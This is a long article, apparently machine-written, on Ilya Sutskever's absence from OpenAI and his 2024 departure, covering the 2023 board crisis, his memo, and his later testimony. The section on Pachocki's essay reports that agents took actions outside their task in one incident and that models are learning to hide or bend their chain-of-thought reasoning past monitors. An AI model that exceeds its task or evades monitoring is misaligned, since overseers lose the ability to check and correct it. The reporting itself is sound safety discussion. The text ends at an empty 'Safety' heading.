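# Ilya Sutskever's absence and departure from OpenAI, December 2023 to May 2024

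## Background: Sutskever's place at OpenAI and the failed removal of Altman

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and was its chief scientist until May 2024. In November 2023, as a member of OpenAI's board, he voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, but within days he backed Altman's return. For almost six months after that, OpenAI did not say publicly what position Sutskever held. On 14 May 2024 he announced that he was leaving. There was little evidence about why he left until he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, brought against OpenAI and its leaders. He testified first in a pre-trial deposition on 1 October 2025 and then at the trial on 11 May 2026.

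According to Mollman's *Who is Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever spent his first years in Soviet Russia, grew up in Jerusalem from the age of five, and studied at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2012 he, Hinton and a fellow student built AlexNet, a network that learned to identify objects in photographs far better than most researchers had thought possible. Google bought their small company and hired him. Musk persuaded him to leave for OpenAI in 2015, and has since called that recruitment the "linchpin" of OpenAI's success. Sutskever later played a key part in GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT.

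### A nonprofit board over a company with investors

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and commits itself to a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, whereas the directors of an ordinary company owe their duty to the company and its shareholders.

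In 2019 the OpenAI nonprofit set up a company, OpenAI LP, to raise money from investors. OpenAI (2019) explained in a post by Sutskever and Greg Brockman, then chairman and chief technology officer, that building the most capable systems would take billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, which for the first round of investors was a hundred times what they put in, and anything beyond the limit belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Microsoft invested in July 2019, and Brockman told Fortune (2019) that it held a "significant but not majority" stake.

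On paper, then, a handful of directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking anyone who had money in the company. The money itself, most of the computing power and the daily work all came from people the board did not control in the same way. (OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. Musk's suit claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit purpose, and a jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, as KTVU reported in its *Live updates* (2026).)

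### The Superalignment team

By 2023 Sutskever had turned to the narrower problem of how to align an AI system much more intelligent than its makers. Aligning a system means making it act as the people responsible for it intend. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on this problem in *Introducing Superalignment*. Sutskever, who had made the subject his "core research focus", would lead the team with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment.

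OpenAI already trained its models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Sutskever and Leike reasoned that this works only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones, and that with a superintelligence people would often be unable to. The announcement used "superintelligence" rather than "AGI" to stress a much higher level of ability. They proposed to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. AI systems would help people judge the work of other AI systems, and automated searches would look for bad behaviour and for traces of it in a model's internal workings. The team would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to find out whether its methods caught them. Sutskever and Leike gave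 themselves four years and admitted that success was not guaranteed.

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over those four years. Because the amount was based on what OpenAI had in July 2023, it would become a smaller share of the company's total as OpenAI bought more chips. The announcement also did not clearly reserve all of it for the new team, since it assigned the computing power to the problem and expected "many teams" to contribute. Fortune (2024) later reported that OpenAI still never kept the promise, and the team ended when its leaders left.

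### The memo

Sutskever had doubts about Altman before the team was formed. In the deposition he said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened. He would not call this planning, because for most of that time removing Altman had not looked feasible. He agreed that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

OpenAI's board had eight members in March 2019. By November 2023, three of its outside directors from that time had left, and the board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. After these departures, the three independent directors made up half the board, and Sutskever's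 vote could give them a majority.

Sutskever had talked to the three independent directors about Altman, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo by his recollection, asked whether he had screenshots. This led him to write a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. The remaining pages gave examples, including an episode involving the researcher Jakub Pachocki. Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he felt that Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions. When asked in his deposition what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered "Termination". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

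Early press accounts gave a different explanation. Mollman and Hetzner, and Ivanova (2023) in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, relayed Bloomberg reports in which unnamed sources said that Sutskever and Altman had fallen out over how fast to sell AI products and how to limit their potential harm. The sworn evidence only partly supports this explanation, though Sutskever's work made it plausible. The memo's central charge concerned honesty and management. Toner likewise described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, involving Altman's candour and his resistance to the board's oversight, in testimony quoted by Fortune (2026). But Sutskever connected honesty with safety. He testified at the trial that the way Altman behaved did not help with "any grand goal", and that this applied to building safe AGI too, according to Reuters in *Ex-OpenAI exec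 Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023 Sutskever told Altman that the board had dismissed him. OpenAI (2023) stated publicly that the reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and quit the same day. SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a report that three senior researchers had followed him, including Pachocki, then director of research.

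Sutskever said in the deposition that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about Altman's removal, and denied a newspaper's later claim that he had expected them to cheer. He stayed off the internet for most of the weekend, so he learned late that Microsoft was offering to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. Executives told the board directly that OpenAI would not survive unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would go against the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but his own answer at that point was "definitely" no.

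That weekend the directors also discussed a proposal for Anthropic, a rival AI company led by former OpenAI employees, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever disliked this option too, though the other directors were "a lot more supportive". In 2019 he had put his name to a post saying OpenAI was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values if that would avoid a race. Asked why he did not want this merger, he said, "I just didn't want to." The talks ended almost at once over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

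By Monday 20 November most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless every current director resigned. Hetzner and Ivanova counted more than 500 signatures out of some 700 employees that day. *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 relaying a Bloomberg report, gives the final count as over 700 out of about 770. The letter told the directors that they lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI. Sutskever, himself one of the directors, signed it. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote on X the same day, adding that he had never meant to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite the company.

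He testified at the trial that he reversed his position because he felt that unless he did, "the company would be destroyed", as quoted in Hemmadi's *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (2026). There is decent support for this account. The threat was real and in writing, and Murati, who also worked for Altman's return, has since said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without it. Sutskever's dislike of the merger also suggests that he wanted OpenAI to continue as OpenAI. A less flattering motive is possible, since he owned a stake in the company that he testified was worth about $7 billion in May 2026. Musk's lawyer asked whether he had worried about losing it that weekend, and he said he had not. Nothing in his testimony about those days contradicts him, though only he could know whether this is true.

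Sutskever publicly regretted taking part in the board's action, but he never withdrew his charges against Altman. In his deposition he confirmed that the memo's opening lines had been his view when he wrote them, and he confirmed the memo again at the trial. He therefore helped bring back a chief executive whom he had accused in writing, weeks earlier, of habitual lying. The reason he gives concerns the company's survival, not a change of mind about Altman.

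### His later judgement of the process

Sutskever was more critical of how the board had handled Altman's removal. He said in the deposition that the process "was rushed", and he blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters".

OpenAI's lawyer then took Sutskever through the memo page by page, and his answers showed that it relied heavily on Murati. Most or all of the screenshots had come from her, as had a claim about Brockman's exit from an earlier employer. She had also told Sutskever that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, a claim she had heard from another executive. Sutskever had not checked either claim with the people concerned. When asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." The memo suggested several colleagues whom the directors might want to question, but he did not know whether anyone ever had.

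For example, the memo accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed review by the internal safety board before release. Sutskever conceded that he had only thought he knew Altman's position on that review: "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." But in May 2026 the court saw Murati's sworn account of what seems to be the same episode. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a model to skip the safety board, and when lawyers asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no, as Harrison Dupré reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Murati, who had first-hand knowledge, therefore stood by what she had passed on about this point, though her testimony does little to support the rest of the memo. Sutskever said he had learned no facts that changed his view of the episode, but that second-hand knowledge was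 "an invitation for further investigation", which had not happened for lack of time or thought.

### The post of 29 November

Late on 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board, as PBS reported in *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023). The company made his return official on 29 November in a blog post, which Metz attributed to Altman in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (2023). The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a technology executive, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind the dismissal to keep a seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer.

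The post on OpenAI's website consists of two messages to staff, one from Altman and one from Taylor, and includes no statement from Sutskever. Altman wrote that he loved and respected Sutskever and harboured "zero ill will" towards him. Sutskever would no longer serve on the board, but Altman hoped they would keep working together and wrote that the company was "discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI".

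The message is warm but leaves Sutskever's position largely unclear. It does not call him chief scientist or give him any other title. Altman listed 17 colleagues, by first name, as a leadership team ready to run the company without him. The list includes a "Jan", presumably Leike, but not Sutskever. Altman wrote that he would work with Murati on the research plan and the safety work. He thanked Pachocki and the two researchers who had walked out with him for coming back to move "our research forward", and told the staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee during the crisis.

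## What was known about his position from December 2023 to May 2024

At the end of November 2023, OpenAI said it was discussing how Sutskever could continue his work there. It did not announce the outcome until 14 May 2024. In between, Altman took questions about Sutskever on at least three public occasions without saying what job Sutskever held. Nearly everything else came from unnamed sources or was guesswork.

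### December 2023

On Friday 8 December, Business Insider reported in *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever has become invisible at the company* that Sutskever had not appeared at OpenAI's San Francisco offices that week, according to two people familiar with the company. OpenAI's leaders had not yet said officially what his position was, and he had hired his own lawyer. Another person told Business Insider that he was still on Slack, the company's messaging system, and that his drawings and paintings still decorated the office.

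Some of the outlet's sources were pessimistic. A Microsoft insider did not believe that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could ever work well together again, and thought Sutskever and Brockman would be the hardest pair to reconcile. A former OpenAI employee expected engineers loyal to Altman and Brockman to find Sutskever difficult to work with. But a smiling photo of Sutskever and Brockman had been posted to X a week earlier. Sutskever's week away from the office, so soon after the crisis, became significant mainly because he did not come back afterwards.

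The job offer from Musk that later coverage often mentioned was a two-word reply on X. *Elon Musk says Ilya Sutskever … should jump ship for xAI or Tesla* (Mollman, 2023) reports that a user shared the Business Insider article and wrote that Sutskever should join Tesla, and Musk replied "or xAI", the name of his own AI company. In May 2024, *OpenAI's chief scientist departs months after failed Altman ouster* (Moon, 2024) quoted the New York Times columnist Andrew Ross Sorkin as writing that Musk "offered his former colleague a job" in December. Neither article describes a formal offer or any answer from Sutskever.

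The Superalignment team also published its best-known paper that month, on what it called weak-to-strong generalization. Nobody could yet test how well people would supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so the researchers substituted a weaker AI model for the human supervisor. They trained a stronger model on the weaker model's answers and found that the stronger model often did better than the weaker one.

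Sutskever was one of the paper's twelve authors, so he had contributed to the team's research at some point, but the author list doesn't show when. Research papers usually take months, and someone who stopped work on 17 November could still have been listed on a paper published in December.

His last known post on X before the long silence was in the same month. Analytics India Magazine's *Ilya Sutskever* describes it as an announcement that he was working on aligning superhuman AI systems, whose complex and creative behaviour people could not fully understand. This closely matches the paper's subject, so he was probably drawing attention to the paper. If so, the post is decent evidence that he still wanted to be publicly associated with the team's work, but weak evidence that he was doing any of it in December.

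### Altman's answers, January to March 2024

On the day the Business Insider report appeared, a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's removal in November 2023. For the next three months, while reporters were asking Altman about Sutskever's job, the firm was investigating a dispute between the two men. Sutskever confirmed in the deposition that the firm had interviewed him. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had any reason to question the investigation's integrity, he said he had been "too removed from those procedures" to judge.

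An interviewer first asked Altman about Sutskever's position at Davos on 17 January. According to Axios' *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in "uncomfortable" ways* (2024), Altman said he had no update on whether Sutskever would return in a senior role and was not sure of the "exact status" of his employment. Axios called this surprising, and it is hard to take literally, since a chief executive can find out whether a co-founder is still employed. Altman may have meant that he and Sutskever had not agreed on what Sutskever would do next, or he may have been avoiding the subject during the review.

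Journalists did not know what Sutskever's position was. In January 2024, VentureBeat called him OpenAI's "former chief scientist" but added that his role was unclear. In March, Brownell noted in *‘Shockingly painful’* (2024) that his LinkedIn profile still listed him as chief scientist, and that neither he nor OpenAI had said anything publicly about his future. He did not respond to her requests for comment.

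WilmerHale's review ended on 8 March, after the firm had examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary but not the full report. The summary does not name Sutskever and refers only to the "prior Board", of which he had been a member. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. The new board then declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman, both of whom Sutskever had criticised in memos, and gave Altman back his board seat.

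This was a defeat for Sutskever's side of the argument, whatever his own standing in the company. In a joint statement that Sutskever did not join, Toner and McCauley responded that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", as O'Brien and Hadero reported for the Associated Press.

Altman told reporters on a video call that day, "I think Ilya loves OpenAI," and said he hoped they would keep working together. O'Brien and Hadero reported that he declined to state Sutskever's current position, though they themselves wrote that Sutskever had kept his job as chief scientist. Heath reported in *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI's board after investigation into sudden firing* that Altman also said on the call that there was "nothing to announce" and that "Ilya is awesome".

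Altman's longest answer came ten days later, on a podcast hosted by the computer scientist Lex Fridman. Fridman began by asking whether Sutskever was a hostage in a secret nuclear facility, a joke already circulating online. Altman said no. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he said he loved and respected Sutskever but could say nothing "about his plans right now", which was "a question for him". He hoped they would work together for the rest of his own career. When Fridman asked why Sutskever had been so quiet, Altman again would not speak for him, but he mentioned a recent dinner party where Sutskever had played with a puppy and been "in a very silly mood".

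The only new fact is the dinner party, which means the two men were still meeting socially in early 2024. In the interview's exchange about Sutskever, Altman gave no assurance that Sutskever was still employed at OpenAI, although Analytics India Magazine reported that Altman had given one.

Altman's warmth may have been sincere, but it did not reflect the state of their relationship. At the trial in May 2026, a lawyer for OpenAI said that Sutskever had been estranged from Altman and Brockman ever since the removal, although they had tried to repair the relationship, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. The dinner shows that they had not stopped all contact, but the lawyer's account suggests that Altman was expressing a hope when he talked of working together for decades, and that little had been settled.

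### Whether he was still working

Reports published when he left in May gave two accounts of the previous six months. In one, he had stopped working at OpenAI in November. In the other, he had stayed away from the office but continued to lead the Superalignment team.

The account that Sutskever had stopped working is better supported than the account that he was co-leading the Superalignment team remotely. Moon, drawing on the New York Times, wrote that he had not been seen in the office since the failed removal of Sam Altman. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Newser, reported that he had never meaningfully returned to work and that Pachocki informally led research in the meantime. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gives the most specific version. Kahn asked people familiar with the team's work about the reports that Sutskever was co-leading it remotely, and they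 denied them. They said that after Thanksgiving, 23 November, he had no access to the team's work and no part in directing it.

The same people also complained about a shortage of computing power. OpenAI set each team's share of chips every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's extra requests. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access had become worse after November, and that only Sutskever had enough influence to argue successfully for its share. A sixth thought the shortage had existed from the start. If Sutskever was leading the team from home that winter, he was apparently not doing what it most needed from him, which was to argue for more computing power.

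There is much less evidence that he was working remotely. In *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a May 2024 discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that he "has been working remotely", citing a Vox article. Another pointed out that OpenAI's credits for GPT-4o, released the day before he left, list him under "additional leadership". Like his name on the December paper, that credit could reflect earlier work, because OpenAI had been working towards such a model for years.

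Kahn's sources were anonymous and could speak only about the Superalignment team, so they could not rule out that Sutskever advised Altman privately or thought about research on his own. The newspapers may also have talked to some of the same people. Still, Kahn's account is a direct denial by people in a position to know, and nobody at OpenAI said on the record during those months that Sutskever was working. He probably remained an employee, and perhaps the team's leader in name, while doing little or no work for the company. Kahn writes that Sutskever did not formally leave until May.

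### "What did Ilya see?"

With no official explanation, people online supplied their own. The most popular began before anyone had noticed that he was missing, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on X late on 23 November 2023, "Seriously though — what did Ilya see?" Andreessen was an unlikely person to start it, since he was known for ridiculing people who feared AI. A few hours later Musk replied, "Yeah! Something scared Ilya enough to want to fire Sam. What was it?" *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) includes the exchange. Musk repeated the point at a New York Times conference, saying that Sutskever had "a strong moral compass" and that the world should know his reason.

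One possible answer to the popular question of what Sutskever had seen was a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). Earlier that Thursday, Reuters had reported that several OpenAI researchers wrote to the board before Altman's removal to warn that a new AI could threaten humanity. OpenAI then acknowledged the project to its staff. Q* could reportedly pass basic mathematics tests, which some employees took as a sign of real reasoning and a possible step towards AGI. Brownell cites a report by The Information that Sutskever had led the work behind Q*. If that is right, the question is a little odd, because he would have been watching his own project develop rather than discovering someone else's secret.

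The question was at first about why Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman, but as the months passed it also came to be about his absence. By the spring, Fortune (2024) called it "a common refrain" among people who follow AI. When he left, Samuel's *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded* described the meme as the theory that he had gone because he saw something horrifying, such as a system that could destroy humanity. Her sources instead talked about safety-minded employees losing trust in Altman.

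In March, Fridman asked Altman about the theory that Sutskever had seen AGI. "Ilya has not seen AGI," Altman answered. "None of us have seen AGI." He added that Sutskever took the safety of AGI very seriously, including its effects on society, and called him "a credit to humanity" for how much he worried about getting it right. Altman would say only that OpenAI was not ready to talk about Q*.

Altman had good reasons to deny having AGI, whether or not the denial was true. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's terms with Microsoft covered only technology short of AGI. Musk was also suing OpenAI by then, partly on the ground that there was a strong case for calling Q* AGI. Altman's denial covered only AGI, so Sutskever could still have seen something else that alarmed him.

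Better evidence against the theory comes from people with no interest in protecting Altman. Toner, who had voted to dismiss him, told the Wall Street Journal within weeks that the decision "wasn't about AI safety, it was about a lack of trust", which Mollman quoted in December. WilmerHale reached the same conclusion about the board's decision, although it was working for the new board. Sutskever himself testified that he had considered Altman's removal for a year or more, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden fright in the autumn of 2023.

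## The announcement of 14 May 2024, the new chief scientist and the attempt to bring Sutskever back

Sutskever ended his silence on Tuesday 14 May 2024 with a short post on X announcing that he was leaving OpenAI. The day before, the company had introduced GPT-4o, a model that works with speech and images as well as text, in one of its biggest launches of the year. There is no good evidence that anyone planned the timing.

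### The farewell statement

Sutskever presented the departure as his own choice. His announcement began, "After almost a decade, I have made the decision to leave OpenAI." (OpenAI was about eight and a half years old.) He called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and wrote that he was confident it would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". investingLive's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever is leaving the firm* (2024) has the full text.

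Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would succeed under the leadership of Altman, Brockman and Murati "and now, under the excellent research leadership" of Pachocki. He had accused Altman and Brockman in his memos the previous autumn. Whether or not he meant the praise, he could have expressed confidence in OpenAI without naming anyone. Murati left the company that September.

He then thanked his colleagues, wrote that he would miss them, and said he was excited about what came next, "a project that is very personally meaningful to me". He promised details "in due time". Fortune took this to suggest that he was leaving to pursue personal interests rather than over safety concerns. That is a natural reading, but Sutskever did not write that he was leaving because of the project. He also did not mention the events of November, his six months away or the Superalignment team, whose other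 leader, Leike, resigned within hours.

### Altman's message to staff

OpenAI (2024) published a message from Altman to the staff on the same day. It begins "Ilya and OpenAI are going to part ways," which leaves open who made the decision. Altman called this "very sad" and described Sutskever as a dear friend and "easily one of the greatest minds of our generation". He wrote that Sutskever's warmth and compassion were less well known than his brilliance but no less important, and that OpenAI "would not be what it is without him". He also said he was grateful to have worked with someone "so focused on getting to the best future for humanity".

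Altman's only explanation for the departure was that Sutskever had "something personally meaningful he is going to go work on", almost the same phrase that Sutskever used. Sutskever also already knew that Pachocki would lead research. The two men had probably coordinated their statements, or at least seen each other's, so Altman's message is not independent evidence about why Sutskever left.

Altman did not mention November either. Metz (2024) reports in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that OpenAI did not immediately answer Bloomberg's request for comment. Her article also attributes to Sutskever a line about his own future from OpenAI's November blog post, but the line was Altman's.

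Brockman also posted a tribute on X, thanking Sutskever for being his co-founder, his friend and the officiant at his civil wedding.

Altman used the rest of his message to introduce the new chief scientist, Pachocki, whom he called "also easily one of the greatest minds of our generation". He said Pachocki had run many of OpenAI's most important projects and would lead the company to "rapid and safe progress" towards its mission. Sutskever had written of AGI that was safe and beneficial, but had not mentioned speed.

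### Jakub Pachocki

Pachocki has a doctorate in theoretical computer science from Carnegie Mellon University and had worked at OpenAI since 2017. He led the development of OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 and beat the reigning world champions in 2019. He later led the development of the language model GPT-4. OpenAI also credited him with helping to turn the company towards scaling, or getting better results by training larger networks with more computing power. He was director of research until his promotion.

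Pachocki considered Sutskever his mentor, according to The Decoder, but he quit in November over Altman's dismissal, which Sutskever had voted for, and came back with Altman. Semafor relayed reports that he then took over Sutskever's responsibilities, which agrees with the Wall Street Journal's account of who led research during Sutskever's absence. If so, Pachocki had been doing the chief scientist's job for about six months before OpenAI gave him the title in May.

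The succession is more awkward because of an episode that Sutskever described about twenty pages into his memo. He summed it up as Altman "lying, undermining Mira, undermining Ilya, and pitting Jakub against Ilya". In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked him what the lying had been. He answered that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". The lawyer then asked whether he had perceived that as lying. Sutskever's lawyer objected that the questions were close to harassment, and Sutskever never answered.

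A manager may tell two people conflicting things to deceive them, but he may also do it because he avoids disagreements or has changed his mind. Sutskever was better placed to judge this episode than the ones he knew only through Murati, because Altman had made one of the conflicting statements to him directly. He would still have needed Pachocki or someone else to tell him what Altman had said to Pachocki. By Sutskever's account, Altman had set him against Pachocki, who later succeeded him as chief scientist. But Sutskever did not blame Pachocki in his summary or his answer, so the episode is poor evidence of bad feeling between the two researchers.

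OpenAI has not answered this charge in detail. After the deposition became public, its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the board's independent review had "fully examined" the claims and concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders, as quoted in Slashdot's *Why Sam Altman Was Booted From OpenAI, According To New Testimony*. Outsiders cannot check what the lawyers concluded about the Pachocki episode without the full report.

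### Pachocki on safety as chief scientist

Pachocki still held the post in September 2026, when he signed an essay on OpenAI's website as chief scientist. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in mid-2023 when a project called RLSlow produced its first convincing results. They persuaded him that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in a written "chain of thought" before they answer. He and a colleague named Szymon stayed at the office, trying to take in the "sobering fact" that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people.

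This is a first-hand account of something that troubled OpenAI researchers a few months before Altman's removal, so the people who asked what Sutskever had seen were at least partly right about the mood inside the company. But Pachocki does not mention Sutskever, and his own walkout in November shows that someone could be alarmed about the research and still want Altman to stay.

Most of the essay is about alignment. Pachocki distinguishes between getting an AI system to pursue the goal it has been given and getting it to hold principles that still guide it when its instructions are unclear or its situation is unfamiliar. He is mainly worried about the second, because a system may fail to carry what it learned in training over to new circumstances. He describes two ways of training for it, each with a weakness:

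- Developers can reward a model for behaviour that fits a written set of principles. This works well on average, but it depends on which situations the training covered. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents refrained from manipulating people but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what they had been taught.
- Developers can also choose training texts that encourage a model to think in an aligned way. Later training on very hard objectives can undo this, because the model may learn to bend its good-sounding reasoning to whatever achieves the goal.

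Since neither method is reliable, OpenAI needs some way to check the result. It has mainly relied on reading the model's chain of thought. If training judges only the outcome and not the written reasoning, a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in that reasoning. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more of it without writing it down.

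He concludes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, and he wants those standards to be mandatory and enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. In May 2024 Altman had promised that Pachocki would deliver rapid and safe progress, but Pachocki now thinks that the industry may soon have to slow down somewhat.

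Pachocki is still pushing for progress, however. He thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI systems, for example by securing computer networks. He also writes that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors, because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company published a post about its progress on this over the same weekend. A critic could fairly object that a laboratory makes a slowdown less likely if it expects others to slow down while it works on something that would speed everyone up. Pachocki answers that a company has to be at the frontier to influence what happens there, and that OpenAI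 will hold back further scaling on its own if it needs to.

Pachocki describes OpenAI's first priority as building an automated AI researcher and using it to help work on the alignment problem. This is close to the original plan of the Superalignment team, which Sutskever co-led before its leaders left OpenAI and the team was dissolved.

### The attempt to bring him back

On 27 September 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had tried to get Sutskever to return. The article covered wider turmoil at the company, which more than 20 researchers and executives had left that year, according to Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*.

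In Windows Central's retelling, Brockman and Murati visited Sutskever at home with letters from his colleagues. Altman also visited, and expressed disappointment that the company had not found a role for Sutskever in its reorganisation. Sutskever seemed to be coming round to the idea of returning, but Brockman then phoned to withdraw the offer because OpenAI was struggling to find a suitable position for him in the new structure.

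In Beebom's slightly different version, Altman and Brockman brought the cards and letters, which came from researchers and engineers. Both outlets were summarising the same article, so their agreement on the main points is not independent confirmation. Beebom also moves straight from Altman's reinstatement to the visits, which could suggest that they took place during the winter. Windows Central links them to Sutskever's departure and to fears at the time that OpenAI might collapse. This timing fits better with an offer that failed because the company had reorganised without him.

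Sutskever's testimony is compatible with the story but does not confirm it. In October 2025 he estimated that he had last spoken to Brockman about a year and a quarter earlier, which would be the summer of 2024, and to Altman ten months to a year earlier. These are rough guesses, and he was also unsure which month he had resigned, but they suggest that he was still talking to both men after he left.

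If the Journal's account is right, Sutskever's decision was less final than his post made it sound. He was willing to consider returning to Altman's company soon after leaving, so he either expected to pursue his new project there or was prepared to put it off. The account also implies that OpenAI, not Sutskever, ended the discussion. His return would have posed a practical problem, because Pachocki was now chief scientist and Altman would have had to divide the leadership of research between the same two people whom, according to the memo, he had already played off against each other.

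In June 2024 Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company he had founded with the investor Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. This was presumably the project he had mentioned in May. When Musk's lawyer asked him in the deposition what the company was for, he said it was "to do a new and different kind of research".

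## Why he left, and what his statement of confidence shows

In the October 2025 deposition, Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever, "Why did you leave?" Sutskever answered that he had "a big new vision" and that it "felt more suitable for a new company". The lawyer did not ask what had made OpenAI less suitable, and his next question was about Sutskever's shares.

That answer is the most direct evidence of his reasons, but it leaves a lot out. Journalists and commentators have also suggested that he left because he could no longer work with Altman after trying to remove him, or because he had lost faith in how OpenAI handled safety.

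### A new project

Sutskever's sworn answer agrees with his farewell statement, which mentioned a "very personally meaningful" project, but the sworn answer deserves more weight. He gave it 17 months later, when he no longer had a polite goodbye to write. In the same session he confirmed that he had wanted Altman dismissed, which suggests he was not trying to spare Altman's feelings.

His actions also fit a voluntary exit. He announced SSI about a month after leaving, and when the lawyer asked what its "new and different kind of research" meant, he said he had "a new idea of how to do things" and wanted to try it. According to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*, SSI had raised more than $3 billion by the time the deposition became public, and was valued at $32 billion. The project was real, unlike the vague future plans executives sometimes mention to make a forced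 exit look voluntary.

There are also ordinary reasons to try a new idea at a new company. A founder can spend the whole budget on one idea, while at OpenAI Sutskever would have had to compete for chips with teams building products. Pachocki had also been leading research there informally for months.

The new project is a good explanation of why Sutskever resigned in May and what he did next, but it doesn't explain his absence over the previous six months very well. By the best accounts he stopped working in November 2023, and there is no evidence that he had the idea by then. He may have developed it because he was at home with time to think.

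### Broken trust

The failed removal explains the absence much better. Sutskever had tried to oust his chief executive and lost his own board seat. Moon, crediting the New York Times, wrote the day after the farewell statement that staying may have been "untenable" for him. CTech described him as "effectively sidelined" within days of the removal.

Both phrases are journalists' judgements, not Sutskever's, but the memo gives them some support. If Sutskever still believed in 2024 that Altman habitually lied, returning would have meant reporting to someone he could not trust. Altman would have been taking back a colleague who had secretly tried to get him dismissed. The problem also extended to employees, hundreds of whom had threatened to quit over a decision that Sutskever had voted for.

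The main evidence against this explanation is the report that OpenAI's leaders tried to bring him back and that he seemed open to it. If that is right, he did not think the relationship was beyond repair. It is also unclear why he waited six months to leave if the job was untenable. He may have had practical reasons. WilmerHale was investigating the removal until March, and he had hired his own lawyer, so an early resignation might have looked like an admission of fault. But that is a guess, and he has not explained the delay.

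He has also never testified that he left because of Altman, though he could easily have said so at his deposition, where he spent hours answering questions about Altman's conduct.

### Safety

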